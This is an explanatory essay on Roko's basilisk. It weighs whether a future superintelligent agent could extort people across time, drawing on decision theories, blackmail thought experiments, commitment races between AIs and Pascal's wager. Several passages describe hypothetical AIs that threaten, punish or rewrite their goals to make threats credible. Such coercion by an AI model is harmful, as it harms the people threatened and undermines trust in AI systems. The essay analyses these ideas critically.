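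These results are about cooperation that benefits both sides, and threats are harder to analyze. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann considers a threatener and a target who can read each other's code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse to give in, and the threatener would foresee this and not make the threat. He finds it just as plausible that the threatener would verifiably commit to the harm, and that the target would foresee this and give in. He sees no obvious solution. Full mutual knowledge would therefore make a threat across time possible, but wouldn't guarantee that it worked.

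### What people living now can know

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that programs can be "fully transparent to one another in a way humans cannot". A person has no source code to share. The larger problem in Roko's case is that the future agent's code does not exist yet. FairBot begins its proof by inspecting its opponent's program, which a target of Roko's threat cannot do.

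*Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes 2014 comments in which Yudkowsky said that, as he understood the situation, "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target of this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. He had been less sure in 2010, when he told Roko that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail and said he might not know it himself.

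The claim is an expert's judgement about his own unfinished theory, and he gave no proof of it. He also said he knew of further objections but was withholding them in case someone found a way around them, so nobody else can assess those. The objection about knowledge does not depend on his authority, however, because it is hard to name any information about the agent's decision that has reached people living now.

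This obstacle applies only to people who live before the agent. Another commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that this argument would no longer apply once advanced AIs exist. Two AIs that could read each other's code might know enough to threaten each other.

### Short proofs and acausal normalcy

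*Worrying less about acausal extortion* gives a different reason why humans are safe. It argues that you would have to simulate an AI in high resolution to make a conditional deal with it, and that this would take something like a planet-sized brain. By that standard, "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count."

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that such deals don't require simulation. In his essay "Acausal Normalcy", which the same post quotes, he considers two civilisations that cannot communicate but might still reach an agreement by reasoning about each other. Simulating each other would be wasteful, because each simulation would have to contain another, without end. Writing arguments or formal proofs about each other would work better, because these can be short and avoid the regress.

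Critch's preferred tool is Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of Löb's theorem. It shows that an agent will do x if its rule is to do x whenever it can prove the conditional "if it is provable that I do x, then I do x". Any proof that the agent does x also proves the conditional, since a conditional is true whenever its second half is. By the agent's rule, such a proof would lead it to do x. This is just what the conditional says, so the conditional is now proved, and by its rule the agent does x.

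If Critch is right, the size of the human brain is a poor reason for reassurance, because Alice can predict Bob without simulating all of him. If ten lines of his code decide whom he punishes, and she can verify that nothing overrides them, she needs only those lines. A proof saves her computation, but she still needs true premises about Bob, which she gets from his code. A target who makes up the premises can construct a valid proof about an agent that nobody will ever build, and would construct the same proof whatever the real agent was like.

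Critch was not defending threats. He thinks bargaining with one distant party at a time is inefficient, and he contrasts his approach with stories about a single agent that treats people badly, such as the basilisk. He would rather ask what a great many civilisations could all endorse, including norms against harming one another. He compares this inquiry to moral philosophy and suspects that many ordinary human values are already among the answers. He calls the resulting norms "acausal normalcy".

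Nobody needs another agent's source code to take part in that inquiry, because the question is what reflective beings in general would accept. This makes it a poor way to learn what Roko's threat requires people to know, which is whether one particular agent will hurt one particular group even at some loss to itself. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* treats the whole topic as unsettled. It says that humans probably cannot take part in any such society yet, and that even if they could, they would be like a child in a room full of adults, some friendly and some not.

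### The claim that a simple argument is enough

In April 2026 a LessWrong user called Horosphere published *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, which challenges Yudkowsky's claim. Horosphere argues that most of a superintelligent mind would have no bearing on whether it tortures people, because that decision would depend on the logic of the threat, which is simple enough for a human to follow. If Critch's norms require only a simple understanding of other minds, then extortion requires no more than that either. Horosphere adds that the norms might not protect humans anyway, just as humans leave animals out of their own agreements.

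Barasz and colleagues quote an old argument that two rational players will make the same choice for the same reason that two good students get the same answer to an arithmetic problem. Neither student has to know how the other's brain works. If a person and a future agent both worked out correctly whether the agent would gain by punishing non-helpers, they would also reach the same answer.

But this calculation has no unique answer. If people help exactly when the correct answer is "yes, punishing is worthwhile", then a punisher gets help it would not otherwise have had, and "yes" is correct. If people refuse either way, punishing uses resources and gains nothing, so "no" is correct. Horosphere partly concedes this, writing that a "yes" would validate itself and that a "no" potentially could too.

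The post cites the many people the idea deeply disturbs as evidence for deciding between h1 and h0. But these people are reacting to something they read and would be just as disturbed if no future agent ever punished anyone, so their fear supports h1 and h0 equally.

FairBots escape a similar circle because their code makes them cooperate when they find a proof that the other will cooperate, and each can verify that the other's code does the same. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* also describes a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. This program sounds more generous than FairBot, yet two copies of it defect against each other, again because of a version of Löb's theorem. A person who knows roughly how an argument goes, but not which rule the other side follows, can easily predict the wrong outcome.

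The post also considers an AI that works through all of the human's reasoning in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. Horosphere accepts that an agent following EDT might do this. For an agent following a logical decision theory, Horosphere replies that if it can discard the reasoning, the human was wrong to think the reasoning sound. But here Horosphere concedes the point Yudkowsky needs, because a target can't tell whether the agent will discard the reasoning.

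LessWrong readers voted the post down to −8. That does not refute its argument, but one critic usefully suggested testing whether acausal blackmail makes sense by writing out, at least in rough code, an agent that reasons its way into being blackmailed, and then checking each step. Horosphere declined, partly to avoid becoming "more deeply entangled" and partly because no single possible world would settle the matter. Horosphere also asked critics for a very powerful counterargument, though not necessarily a proof, and did not claim to know whether any human is a target.

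### Being a simulated copy

Another reply is that the target may already be inside the agent's computer. In Roko's scheme the agent simulates people from the past, and a person simulated well enough would not know they were in a simulation. *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, a post on the same forum, turns this into an argument from probability.

The paper compares two hypotheses. On the first, the world is as it appears, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever wonders whether to help create an observer who will suffer for refusing to do the same. On the second, people who answered "yes" have filled the universe with simulated observers who are all pondering this question. The paper assumes that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all existing observers. You would then be about 10,000 times more likely to be pondering the question if the second hypothesis were true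 than if the first were.

That factor multiplies the second hypothesis's starting odds, which the post does not give. Odds of one in a billion would become about one in 100,000. The same factor also raises the odds of any other universe crowded with people thinking this thought, including one whose simulators reward those who refuse. The author concedes that the reasoning would apply to any such model and might lead to solipsism. In the comments, they also doubt the sampling assumption, because exactly one observer is "me" on either hypothesis.

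Even if some people were copies, only one of the two dependencies would hold. The agent could run a copy to learn how the original would respond, so its policy could depend on the target. But the target's act would still not depend on the agent's policy, because the original lived before the agent and had no evidence of what it would really do. The copy is a reliable guide to the original only if it has had the same experiences up to the moment of choice, so the agent has to withhold that evidence from the copy too. Both will therefore choose exactly as they would if the agent punished nobody. An agent that wants to know what the original would do can run the copy up to that moment and then stop.

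### When only the agent can predict

A superintelligent AI might predict people almost perfectly while remaining opaque to them. Baumann reports an argument that this asymmetry favours the person, who is the weaker predictor. The AI can see the person's precommitments, but the person cannot see the AI's, so the person can commit first and the AI has to respond to that commitment.

In the two-step game, if the agent sees that a target would refuse whatever the agent did, h1 and h0 are both zero. Punishing this target would lower the agent's payoff by 1 and gain it nothing. The agent cannot respond with a visible commitment of its own, because the target cannot see its code. Seeing that a target would give in does not help the agent either, unless the target can tell a punisher from an agent that spares everyone.

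Baumann reports the argument without endorsing it. He also thinks it is an open question whether commitment tactics work at all between agents that follow updateless decision theory, because such an agent might choose to ignore any evidence that makes the other side's commitment more credible.

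## Should a person who can be threatened refuse to give in?

Suppose that a future agent would punish non-helpers and that a target can foresee this. In the two-step game, the target then gets −10 for helping and −100 for refusing, so giving in looks sensible. The argument for refusing is that a threatener who can predict people has no reason to threaten those who never give in. Decision theorists have mostly studied this idea using ordinary blackmailers, who live at the same time as their victims and can write to them.

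### The letter

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that, once started, sends the victim a letter and then publishes the information, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Only the victim can stop the program, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the victim perfectly, and because she does not want to incriminate herself, she starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

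A victim who follows CDT pays. The program is already running, so paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. A follower of EDT also pays, because once the letter has come, refusing would be news of the much larger loss. (Strictly, this comparison needs some chance of error, since a perfect predictor would never have written to someone who refuses.)

Functional decision theory (FDT), one of the logical theories, recommends refusing even after the letter arrives. The blackmailer has a model of the victim's decision procedure, so the procedure's output determines both what the victim does and what the blackmailer predicts. If the procedure outputs "pay" in response to a letter, the blackmailer starts the program and the victim loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she never starts the program and the victim loses nothing.

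A follower of CDT takes the letter as given whether they consider paying or refusing, while a follower of FDT imagines that refusing would have prevented it. Followers of CDT and EDT can still see the advantage of being someone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both would pay for a chance to commit to refusing before the blackmailer made her prediction.

A follower of CDT who was certain of the punishment would help, because helping now would cause the agent to spare them later. The logical theories might lead an agent to carry out its threat, but they also give the target a reason to refuse. Mechanical blackmail therefore suggests the opposite of what journalists sometimes write, which is that Roko's argument threatens only people who accept timeless decision theory.

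Yudkowsky drew this conclusion in 2010, in the comment announcing his ban on Roko's post. He thought there was an obvious equilibrium in which people make every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He acknowledged that nobody had yet proved this formally.

### How good the predictor has to be

Suppose the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability q, whether the victim would pay or refuse. Let L be the harm and D the demand. A victim with a policy of refusing gets the letter only when she predicts wrongly, and then loses L, so this policy costs (1 − q) × L on average. A victim with a policy of paying gets the letter when she predicts correctly, and loses D, so that policy costs q × D. Refusing is the better policy if

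(1 − q) × L < q × D, or equivalently q > L / (L + D).

If the harm is $1,000,000 and the demand is $1,000, the threshold is about 99.9%. Against a blackmailer who was right 99% of the time, a refuser would lose $10,000 on average and a payer only $990. The table also applies the formula to the two-step game, where the target loses 10 by helping.

| Case | Harm | Demand | Refusing is better if q is above |
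|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 99.9% |
| Two-step game | 100 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Two-step game with a far worse punishment | 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.999% |

The last row shows a difficulty with simply resolving to ignore Roko's threat. The worse the punishment, the closer to perfect the agent's predictions must be for refusing to be the better policy.

The formula assumes that the blackmailer predicts payers and refusers equally accurately, that she threatens everyone she expects to pay and nobody else, and that the harm always follows a refusal. It also assumes that the victim meets her only once and treats a loss a thousand times larger as a thousand times worse. Without the first assumption, refusing is better if payers get the letter more than L/D times as often as refusers do. In mechanical blackmail, L/D is 1,000.

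Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who always recognises payers but mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT still recommends refusing. They add that FDT would recommend paying if the error rate were 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

The formula also assumes that the blackmailer judges each victim separately, but Roko's agent might have a single policy for everyone. In the two-step game, punishing non-helpers is worthwhile if it makes more than about 2% of targets give in. If 10% gave in, the agent would punish all the others, including people who had firmly resolved to ignore threats. Refusing protects a target only if the agent can tell that that target would refuse, or if nearly everyone else refuses too.

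### Why a CDT agent stays exposed

A follower of CDT would like to be a refuser, but Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a CDT agent that could rewrite its own code would solve only part of the problem.

In their counterfactual blackmail problem, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict it perfectly. He has a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by sending him $100 million. He is cautious and releases it only if he is sure the AI will pay. A CDT agent pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher releases the virus. The demand is large compared with the harm, so by the formula above, refusing would be the better policy against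 any predictor who was right more than 60% of the time.

If the AI can rewrite itself to refuse before the researcher gets its code, CDT recommends doing so. The rewrite would cause him to find that the AI refuses, so he would leave the virus alone.

In the retro blackmail problem, the researcher copies the AI's original code before the AI has a chance to rewrite itself. He uses the copy to predict what the AI will do with that chance, and decides afterwards whether to release the virus. An AI that would rewrite itself to refuse is therefore safe. But a CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what he finds in the copy. If he expects it to pay, he will release the virus, and it will do better if it is able to pay. If he expects it to refuse, it gains nothing by changing. So it leaves its code alone, and the researcher, who foresees this, releases the virus and the agent loses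 $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

Rewriting itself earlier would not help the agent. The new version would take account of predictions based on its code after the rewrite, but it would still treat predictions based on older copies as beyond its control, so anyone with the original code could exploit it. Choosing whole policies instead of single acts solves counterfactual blackmail but not retro blackmail, unless the agent also treats the researcher's prediction and its own decision as the same output.

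A person has no source code, but a predictor could work from years of their letters, posts and habits. According to CDT, if the person resolves to refuse after those records end, the resolution cannot change the prediction. The predictor may still have foreseen the resolution.

EDT has a different weakness. Soares and Fallenstein suppose that the trading AI sees a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will not. He tells the AI all this. Paying cannot prevent a scandal, but it would prove there isn't one, so an AI that follows EDT pays. On average, an AI that pays loses about $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

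### Taking the larger loss on purpose

Derek Parfit raised the main objection to such policies in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines sharing a desert island with a man who always carries out his threats and has a bomb that would kill them both. The man forces Parfit to work as a slave by threatening to set it off. Parfit frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, someone who visibly disregards threats, because threatening him is then pointless. But one day the man forgets that Parfit has changed and threatens to set off the bomb unless Parfit gives him a coconut. Parfit refuses, knowing that the bomb will go off, and they both die. He thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut.

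The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a blackmailer will reveal something that would ruin you unless you pay her $1. She is extremely good at predicting people but not perfect, and you are certain you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. If you had been the kind of person who refuses to pay, she would probably not have blackmailed you, but you cannot change that now.

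The recommendation that Schwarz finds insane applies to fewer cases than his example suggests. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the formula gives a threshold of 99.9999%, so FDT would recommend paying the dollar to any blackmailer who was wrong more than about once in a million times.

Supporters of FDT say that its followers end up better off. Schwarz replies that among people who have received the letter, those who pay do far better, though refusers may do better over their whole lives because fewer of them receive one. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should care about whole lives, but he doesn't think this settles which act is rational. He also concedes that neither side can prove its judgement about the $1 case from neutral premises.

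One commenter objected that a perfect predictor would never send the letter to someone who would refuse, so the situation in which refusing loses is impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. Another reader suggested that the person who seems to be holding the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, in which case refusing prevents the blackmailer from sending the letter. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

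Schwarz also points out that people can refuse blackmail without giving up CDT, if they are proud or vengeful enough to prefer ruin to giving in. In mechanical blackmail, the victim would have to value not giving in at more than $999,000. The blackmailer would then foresee the refusal and leave the victim alone.

In *A critique of functional decision theory*, William MacAskill (2019) argues that functional decision theory (FDT) violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the best one. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. You can see that the left box contains a bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected you to take the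 right box. If she had expected you to take the left one, she would have left it empty. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because people who would take it even when they see a bomb almost always find it empty and save $100.

Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, defends the recommendation in a reply to MacAskill. He thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and judge a policy by its results across all the situations that could have arisen. The story implies that the left box could have been empty, so the $100 saved in those cases counts. MacAskill replies that once you have tasted two sandwich fillings, it would be absurd to choose between them by your earlier beliefs about which you prefer. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to eat whichever sandwich you turned out to like.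 His answer works for sandwiches because nobody predicted the choice. In the bomb and letter cases, the two sides still disagree about whether to judge the choice by what the person believed before learning what had happened or by what they know afterward.

MacAskill's own solution is to assess acts and dispositions separately. A target who could become disposed to refuse blackmail may have good reason to do so, but would still act irrationally by refusing, because paying is the right act. David Lewis had taken much the same view of nuclear retaliation.

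Another of MacAskill's objections limits how much protection FDT could give. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, without modeling anyone's reasoning. FDT would probably treat this as a statistical correlation and recommend the same choice as CDT. Similarly, a blackmailer might write to wealthy people over 60 because most of them pay. Refusing wouldn't have kept any of them from getting the letter, so FDT would recommend paying. MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. A calculator that puts a minus sign before every positive answer could be computing something different, or the sign could mean "plus" where the calculator was made.

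Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory does best in every possible situation, since someone could always reward or punish people for the theory they follow. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what people do and not on how they decide. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses, but they don't define fairness precisely. MacAskill considers their argument weak without a precise definition.

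The debate had moved little by mid-2026. That June, a critic wrote that FDT's followers would be worse off if a government tortured everyone who believed in the theory. A defender replied that one could invent such a government for any theory. In July, another contributor described the two sides as stuck and suggested reading the theories popular on LessWrong as advice about which commitments to make. That reading would agree with MacAskill about dispositions, but it doesn't settle what to do once the letter has arrived.

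### Committing first

So far the blackmailer has predicted how the victim will respond and adapted to that prediction. She could instead commit to the threat without considering the victim's response. A victim who refused would then suffer the harm and wish they had been willing to give in.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) discusses consequentialists, his term for agents that choose acts only by their expected consequences and do not care whether someone's past malice created their options. He describes them as bullies because they make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and as cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away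 the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

An agent falls behind in the race to commit when it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. Thinking carefully about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, and agents may commit too early as a result. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They use different rules for what counts as a fair share, so a request that seems reasonable to one looks like bullying to the other. When they meet years later, neither can back down and they go to war. He thought that AIs could make more devastating commitments than people can, because they could alter their own code. He was not certain that this would be a serious problem.

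Baumann argues that the weaker predictor can commit first, but whether this would help Roko's target depends on the agent. A target who resolves to refuse before considering the threat may deter an agent that adapts to that resolution, but not one that will punish non-helpers whatever it discovers about them.

A small number of such agents could make refusing the worse policy. Suppose a proportion s of threateners threaten everyone and always carry out their threats, while the rest predict perfectly and threaten only people who will pay. Someone who always refuses then loses s × L on average, and someone who always pays loses D. Paying is better if more than 0.1% of threateners are of the first kind, using the figures from mechanical blackmail, or more than 10%, using those from the two-step game.

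### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get drawn into such races. He illustrates his alternative with a game in which he and another player can share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. He regards $5 each as fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings the other player slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early they commit to it.

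For any demand x above $5, the same rule is to agree with a probability just below 5/x.

| Demand | Agree slightly less often than | The demander's average is just under | The other player's average is just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83.3% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5 | $0.56 |

Always giving in to a demand for $6 would leave a player with $4, so the rule costs about $0.67 on average when the demand comes anyway. But the rule does less damage than refusing outright when the players honestly disagree about what is fair, because a player who thinks $6 is the fair share still gets a deal about five times in six.

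In blackmail the fair payment is zero, but the target may not have to refuse every time, because the threatener usually loses something by carrying out the threat. If the threatener gains G from compliance and loses c by carrying out the threat, the threat is unprofitable to make when the target gives in with a probability below c / (G + c). In mechanical blackmail, c is $1,000,000 and G is $1,000, so refusing slightly more than 0.1% of the time is enough to make the blackmail unprofitable. In the two-step game the limit is 2%, so only targets who almost never give in could discourage Roko's agent.

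Even this works only if the threatener responds to what it expects to gain. Kokotajlo replied that sensible agents would probably handle the problem well, but he was not confident that the AIs people actually build would be sensible in this way. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and could not turn Yudkowsky's example into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to solve. He said he had been describing properties that a solution should have and did not claim to have derived one.

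### What nobody has proved

A proof that a decision theory makes its followers immune to threats would need an exact statement of the theory. To apply functional decision theory (FDT), an agent has to work out what would be different if its decision procedure gave an output that it doesn't actually give. This means supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true, and Schwarz notes that in ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends on its procedure's output, and they call finding such maps perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The presentation of FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) also relies on this kind of dependence.

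Yudkowsky's equilibrium also requires a way to distinguish blackmail from trade. "Help me or I will hurt you" is plainly a threat, but whether many other demands count as threats depends on what each side was entitled to beforehand, which Kokotajlo's two AIs disagree about. Kokotajlo has suggested giving an agent a strict rule against giving in to anything it classifies as exploitation. A much more intelligent opponent might then search for demands that the agent fails to recognise as exploitation.

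An updateless agent refuses only if refusing looks best from its starting beliefs. If it started out believing that many threateners were already committed to punishing anyone who refused, its policy might be to pay, and it would keep to that policy even after learning that such threateners were rare.

In the discussion after Yudkowsky's answer, a critic of Kokotajlo's suggestion argued that threateners could adopt strict rules too. A threatener who expects most people to give in might commit to punishing anyone who doesn't, and then avoid learning anything that would weaken its resolve. Kokotajlo replied that someone who never gives in still cannot be exploited, because nobody gains from threatening them, but he agreed that such a threatener might hurt them anyway.

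## Weighing one imagined agent against others

The objections so far make punishment unlikely, but none rules it out. The unfinished decision theories might favour threats after all, or an agent might punish people for reasons nobody has thought of. A worried target could accept every objection and still see a gamble between a modest sacrifice now and a tiny chance of enormous harm later. If the harm is large enough, it outweighs the sacrifice even after being multiplied by its tiny probability.

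### The wager and the mugging

In the seventeenth century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal used this kind of reasoning to argue that people should try to believe in God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* gives the payoffs as follows, where f1, f2 and f3 are finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

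If someone gives God's existence any positive probability p, however small, wagering for God has an infinite expected value, p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f1, where f1 is the finite payoff of that wager if God does not exist. Wagering against God has only a finite expected value.

However, infinite payoffs can make it impossible to rank options by expected value. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads also has an infinite expected value, because half of infinity is still infinite. So does going out for a hamburger, if there is some chance of wagering for God later. The same problem arises with eternal torture by a future agent. If the target has any chance of being tortured whether or not they help, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to choose one over the other.

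Yudkowsky avoided infinities in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer its shortest description is. Since such numbers take only a few symbols to define, a mugger can increase the stakes much faster than the probability of his claim falls.

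In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger makes an offer instead of a threat. He promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise. The expected gain is 100 happy days minus the one he gives up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

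Roko's threat is closer to Pascal's mugging than to Pascal's wager, because both the payment and the harm can be finite. It also needs no magic, like the version of the mugging in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, which relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the slight chance that everyday actions will affect it.

But a mugger makes his threat in person. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Typing "QWERTYUIOP", for example, might cause vast suffering outside a simulation we live in, but it might just as well prevent it. Another commenter replied that the mugger said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. The mugger's word is weak evidence, because he has an obvious motive to lie, but a target of Roko's threat lacks even that, since the future agent has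 never said anything to anyone.

Another difference is that a person's wager has no effect on whether God exists, whereas helping could make a punishing agent more likely.

### Rival agents

Denis Diderot objected to Pascal that "An Imam could reason just as well this way." This became known as the many-gods objection. There could be gods who reward Muslims, or gods who reward only people who believe in no god. James Cargile showed how easily one can invent more by imagining, for every real number x, a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity.

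Rivals to Roko's agent are just as easy to imagine. One might punish the people who helped create it because it considers their work reckless. Another might punish anyone who gave in to a threat, to discourage people from making threats. At least one person reportedly came to fear that hostile AIs would torture her for trying to save the world. There could also be several agents that each want to exist, and a donor who helped one would have failed to help the others.

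Pascal's defenders have looked for reasons to take one god more seriously than the rest. Jeff Jordan dismisses outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". This test would not favour Roko's agent, which dates from a 2010 blog post. William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity, arguing that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis because perfection settles all God's other attributes. *Betting on God* (1999) rejects that argument. Even if it worked for Pascal, it would not favour Roko's agent, because a benevolent agent that tortures one group of people is a more complicated hypothesis than one that doesn't.

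In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Pasternack considers whether the wager's own features can exclude some kinds of god. Roko's argument also excludes some agents, since it applies only to those that would gain if people expected them to punish. This rules out an agent that punishes out of spite, but not one that punishes to discourage people from helping its competitors.

### Why near-cancellation is not enough

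The rival agents would have to cancel out almost exactly for the target to ignore them all on that basis. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of an agent that punishes non-helpers, and a 0.9-in-a-million chance of one that punishes helpers. Either punishment is a harm of a billion units, and helping means a loss of 50 units. Helping then lowers the expected harm from punishment by 100 units, which is more than the 50 units lost.

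- Refusing has an expected loss of 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000.
- Helping has an expected loss of 0.0000009 × 1,000,000,000 + 50 = 950.

The rival removes nine-tenths of the reason to help, but the remaining expected loss of 100 from not helping is still twice the cost of helping. In general, if p is the probability of punishment for refusing, r the probability of punishment for helping, H the harm and C the cost, helping is better when

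(p − r) × H > C.

The table keeps p at one in a million and C at 50, and shows how large r must be, as a share of p, to make refusing the better choice.

| Harm in units | Expected loss from the agent that punishes non-helpers | Refusing is better if r is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | any share of p |
| 100 million | 100 | more than 50% of p |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | more than 95% of p |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | more than 99.995% of p |

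In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Craig Duncan (2018) derives a condition of the same form for belief in God. He argues that a god who favours sceptics does not defeat the wager just by having a probability above zero. Critics of Pascal often assume that it does, because disbelief then has an infinite expected value too. Duncan imagines two lottery tickets. One wins unless you draw the single white ball from an urn of a million, and the other wins only if you do. Everyone should prefer the first ticket, even if the prize is infinite. He therefore represents salvation by an arbitrarily large finite number, so that the difference between the two gods' probabilities decides the choice.

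Threats from competing agents that all want to exist do not necessarily cancel out either. Suppose that ten possible agents share the one-in-a-million chance equally, each would punish everyone who didn't help it in particular, and the target can help only one. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 1,000. Helping one agent has an expected loss of 950, with 900 from the other nine agents' threats and 50 from helping. Helping stops being worthwhile only when there are at least 20 such agents.

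Refusing can have the lower expected loss under the same calculation. If r were 1.1 in a million instead of 0.9, helping would have an expected loss of 1,150 and refusing 1,000. So the target needs to know which probability is larger, and by how much.

### Is an agent that wants to exist more likely?

There is some reason to think p is larger than r. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses the theory that sufficiently intelligent agents will want to survive because survival helps with almost any final goal. By similar reasoning, most agents would have achieved more if they had existed sooner, so an agent that is angry at having been created seems stranger than one that is glad of it.

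But an agent can want to exist without wanting to punish anyone, since once it exists, its survival doesn't depend on who donated decades earlier. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might rewrite its own goals to make others believe its threats, but only if it cares how they will treat it and they can at least partly observe the change. They expect an agent that quickly became the most powerful in its environment not to change its goals. Roko's agent holds decisive power, and its targets could not observe any such change.

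The most important rivals to Roko's agent are competitors that also want to exist, not its exact mirror images. They have much the same reason to punish people who helped someone else's AI as Roko's agent has to punish people who didn't help. So a target who gives Roko's reasoning a 1 in 10 million chance of being right can't assume that this supplies the difference of 0.1 in a million in the example. If threats across time work, they work for the competitors too. If they don't, any remaining chance of punishment comes from agents that punish for some other reason, and Roko's argument doesn't indicate whom they would punish.

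Duncan finds that two possible gods offset each other in a similar way. He grants that scripture might make a god who saves only Christians slightly more probable than one who saves only sceptics, but he thinks it would be less appalling for a god to reward people for respecting a lack of evidence than for believing without it. He considers both gods very improbable because both would be unjust. He doubts that anyone could judge whether one was even 0.001% more likely, so he concludes that the wager gives no definite answer. A target of Roko's threat could likewise argue that an agent which punished people for helping to build a torturer would at least be punishing something blameworthy.

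In the example, the target would have to know whether p exceeds r by more than one in 20 million. That difference is 200 times smaller than the one Duncan thinks nobody can judge. It is hard to think of any evidence about future agents that could support such an estimate.

However, a difference can be unknown without being zero. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculates every probability, because its estimates would almost never cancel exactly and it would act on whatever tiny difference was left. People can instead decline to assign a probability where they have no evidence. The gamble then gives them no reason to act either way, and they can decide on ordinary grounds whether to give away their money. But someone who always did this might ignore a real danger merely because nothing like it had happened before.

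### What the remedies cost

A target who trusts the numbers in the example needs some other reason not to comply. A policy of refusing threats is only a partial answer. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that it deals with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's, who offers a reward. The policy also wouldn't cover a future agent that was expected to reward its helpers lavishly.

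One remedy is bounded utility, which limits how much any outcome can count. In the example, any limit below 500 million units makes helping a bad bet, because the expected value at stake is then less than 0.0000001 × 500,000,000 = 50 units. The St Petersburg paradox is an independent argument for a limit. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The game has an infinite expected value, so someone with no limit should pay any finite price to play it, which seems absurd.

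The drawback of a limit is that harms beyond it stop mattering. With a limit of 400 million units, a person would prefer a 99.9% chance of losing a trillion units to the certainty of losing 400 million, because the gamble counts as an expected loss of only 399.6 million. A higher limit would make this less troubling, but the threat would again give a reason to act.

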